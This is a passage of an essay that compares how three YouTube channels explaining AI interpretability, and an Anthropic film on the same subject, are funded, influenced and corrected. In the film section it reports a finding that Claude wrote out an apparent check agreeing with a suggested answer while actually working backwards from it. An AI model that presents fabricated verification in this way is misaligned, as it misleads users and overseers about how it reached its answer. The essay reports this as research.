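3Blue1Brown relies mainly on viewers for funding, though most of them pay nothing. Supporters choose how much to pay for each new video and can cap their monthly bill. According to the channel's funding page in September 2025, 3Blue1Brown "no longer does sponsored content". Sanderson had tried sponsors earlier but says he stopped because advertising rewards a maker for reaching as many people as possible, whether or not they get much out of the lesson. He also writes that partnerships with larger institutions nearly always come with conditions.

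3Blue1Brown now has institutional partners through *3b1b Talent*, an online careers fair for companies that want to hire technically minded viewers. The partners include the trading firm Jane Street and several businesses that serve the AI industry, such as MatX, which makes chips for language models, and DeepInfra, which rents out computing power for running them. None of the partners is a laboratory whose interpretability research the videos cover. Sanderson says his test for a partner is whether its technical staff "genuinely love working there".

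Some of these pages include a personal endorsement from Sanderson. In a message on Patreon's page, he praises the "kindness and warmth" of its offices and acknowledges that viewers pay him through the platform.

Sponsor messages in a 2026 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast describe Jane Street as a sponsor of 3Blue1Brown. Jane Street had paid for one of Sanderson's videos years before, and later for a mathematics video contest he co-founded. More recently, it filmed a discussion between Sanderson and four of its employees, which it promotes in *Behind the scenes with 3Blue1Brown*. Jane Street says deep learning is now the largest single driver of its systematic trading.

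This is consistent with the statement about sponsored content only if Sanderson means advertisements inside lessons, or if the policy has changed since September 2025. There is no evidence that a partner has influenced what Sanderson teaches about neural networks, and the 2024 lesson is too critical of the state of knowledge to work well as an advertisement.

Welch Labs has more sources of income. KiwiCo, which sells science and craft kits for children, sponsored the AlexNet video. Welch Labs also sells posters of the activation atlas shown in that video and offers paying supporters ad-free versions. By December 2025, it also had a book, *The Welch Labs Illustrated Guide to AI*, which the video on the adding network promotes for 40 seconds. That video's description names no sponsor. The list of patrons had grown from 15 names in July 2024 to more than 120 by then.

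KiwiCo has no obvious stake in whether people find AI mysterious. The posters are a slightly more serious concern, because selling pictures of the atlas gives Welch a reason to make it look impressive, and it does look more orderly in the video than the research justifies. But that orderly look comes largely from the researchers' own design, and Welch links to the original atlas, which is free to explore.

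Two of Welch's titles exaggerate, but the evidence doesn't support blaming advertising for this. The video with "most complex model" in its title lists no sponsor, and a maker who earns a living from books and patrons needs an audience just as much as one who earns it from advertisements.

### How Rational Animations pays for its videos

Rational Animations has a very different source of money. Open Philanthropy, a funder with roots in effective altruism, has recommended grants to the studio since 2021:

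| Date | Amount |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | $285,000, in two grants |
| May 2023 | $1,000,000 |
| February 2024 | $1,495,355, over two years |

The total is about $2.8 million. Open Philanthropy first listed the 2024 grant as €2,740,000. Good Ventures, a foundation that makes grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, lists half that amount, €1,370,000, on its page *Rational Animations* (2024), following an update in January 2025. Neither page explains the reduction.

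All of this money is for animation costs, and the grants specify the subjects: AI, AI risk, rationality, effective altruism and transformative technology. In 2021, Open Philanthropy sought applications for projects that would expand the community working to reduce global catastrophic risks, and it describes the 2023 grant in similar terms. The video on InceptionV1 came out four months after the 2024 award, so the grants very probably helped pay for it.

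Funding clearly affects which subjects the studio can afford to cover, but it may not affect the studio's conclusions. The founder had already described the channel's mission in much the same words as the funder in 2021, so the funder seems to have chosen a studio that agreed with it. The InceptionV1 video also has only two sentences about danger, which would be surprising if the funder were pressing the studio to alarm people.

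There is direct evidence that an outside group influenced a later Rational Animations video, about AI that keeps getting smarter until it threatens human extinction. The studio made it with ControlAI, which campaigns on that risk. Arthur Frost wrote the script with ControlAI's Andrea Miotti, and the group gave extensive feedback over several drafts. The video ends by asking viewers to support ControlAI. The studio disclosed all this when it released the video. One reader who liked the video objected that tying it to a single organisation would make it go out of date sooner and could make viewers trust it less.

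Such concerns could go to the studio's board, but when Ascani appealed for new members, all three directors were employees and two of them were a couple. Ascani called this "not ideal" and wanted at least two independent members. They would approve strategy and decide matters such as staff pay, but their duties didn't include checking scripts for accuracy.

### Where a viewer would find a correction

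3Blue1Brown's correction is the most open of the three. On the lesson's web page, Sanderson and Sun admit the packing error at the point in the text where it occurs.

Someone who only watches the video still hears Sanderson make the false claim, which runs from about 18:34 to 19:58 in the transcript. He explains that the plot has to be zoomed in because every angle lies between 89 and 91 degrees. This gives viewers a reason not to worry about the zoom, which kept the bad pairs out of sight.

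Text is much easier to correct than video. A maker can rewrite a paragraph in minutes, but a corrected upload normally gets a new address and starts with no views. An easier option is to put the correction at the top of the comments, where a copy of the AlexNet page has a message thanking KiwiCo and giving a discount code.

3Blue1Brown also tries to catch mistakes before release. According to its home page, the channel gives supporters early access to videos and uses their feedback to refine them. If supporters saw the 2024 lesson early, they missed the packing error, which is understandable because the plot looked convincing. The channel has few other people who could catch errors. A page about working with the channel describes it as still "a personal project, not [...] a production studio", though Sanderson accepts pitches and pays freelance co-authors.

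Welch's technical notes disclose two simplifications and a disagreement with the source that a careful viewer would want to know about, but they don't correct mistakes. Only one of the three notes gives a time in the video. They are in the description, below advertisements for the book, so viewers who don't open the description won't see them. The published code is more useful for finding errors, because anyone who can program can run it and may find some that Welch missed. The AlexNet video's description has a good list of references but no such notes, so it doesn't mention that the atlas belongs to a different network.

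Rational Animations publishes its script, so readers can easily search and quote every claim. They can use it to find that the video puts the circuits articles in the wrong month, an error that has not been corrected. The script also contains leftover notes to the animators, so it may differ from the finished narration. Publishing it doesn't help much unless someone checks it, and on one forum where the studio posted it for discussion, the only comment is an automatic summary.

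### When the laboratory makes the film

Anthropic makes its own films about interpretability. In one from August 2025, Ameisen, who also advised Welch, discusses research on Claude with colleagues Josh Batson and Jack Lindsey. AIWorldVision's *Interpretability*, a written summary by a third party, is a useful but rough guide to it. (It has "psychophantic" for "sycophantic".)

According to the summary, the film argues that a model might behave as intended on common tasks but fall back on a different strategy when a task gets difficult. Someone who only skims the thousands of lines of code it writes could miss the change. The researchers want tools that would show what the model is trying to do. This safety argument is missing from what is known of Welch's videos.

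The film is more than an advertisement, because it includes a finding that reflects badly on Claude. The researchers gave Claude a maths problem that was too hard for it, along with a suggested answer. Claude wrote out what looked like a check and agreed with the suggestion, but its activations showed that it had worked backwards from the suggested answer. Still, Anthropic sells Claude and benefits if customers believe that the company can see inside the model, and all three speakers work there. The film has a narrower range of voices than Welch's video, and Welch was at least free to disagree.

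Both the film and *The Dark Matter of AI* present the finding that researchers can change Claude's output by changing something inside it. In the film's example, they replaced Claude's representation of Texas with the one for California, and Claude named Sacramento as the capital instead of Austin. Third-party notes on the Welch Labs video describe setting the values of features in Claude and Gemma. The two accounts keep different caveats:

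| Caveat | Anthropic's film, from a summary | Welch's video, from notes |
|---|---|---|
| The tools often fail | They work about 20% of the time | None reported |
| Many features are still missing | Methods explain a minority of what happens inside | Yes, and it gives the video its title |
| Most of the work is on smaller models | Yes | None reported |
| A strong push may not show how a model normally works | None reported | None reported |
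| Simpler methods may steer a model better | None reported | None reported |

The 20% figure is more useful than Welch's caveat for deciding how far to trust a particular result. Like the figure of about a quarter for attribution graphs, it is only a success rate. Welch's caveat is less precise but harder to miss, because it is in the title, which people see before they start the video.

Anthropic's written material is blunter than either. In a March 2025 article, Anthropic admits that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do". Its information sheet for a general audience, *Unlocking AI understanding*, claims only that researchers can work out what models are "thinking" to "some limited degree".

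Welch couldn't have included AxBench's comparison with simpler methods, because it came out after the video. Anthropic's researchers could have mentioned it in August 2025. Their examples use a newer technique than the one AxBench tested, so the result may not apply to them, but viewers wouldn't learn that anyone had made the comparison.
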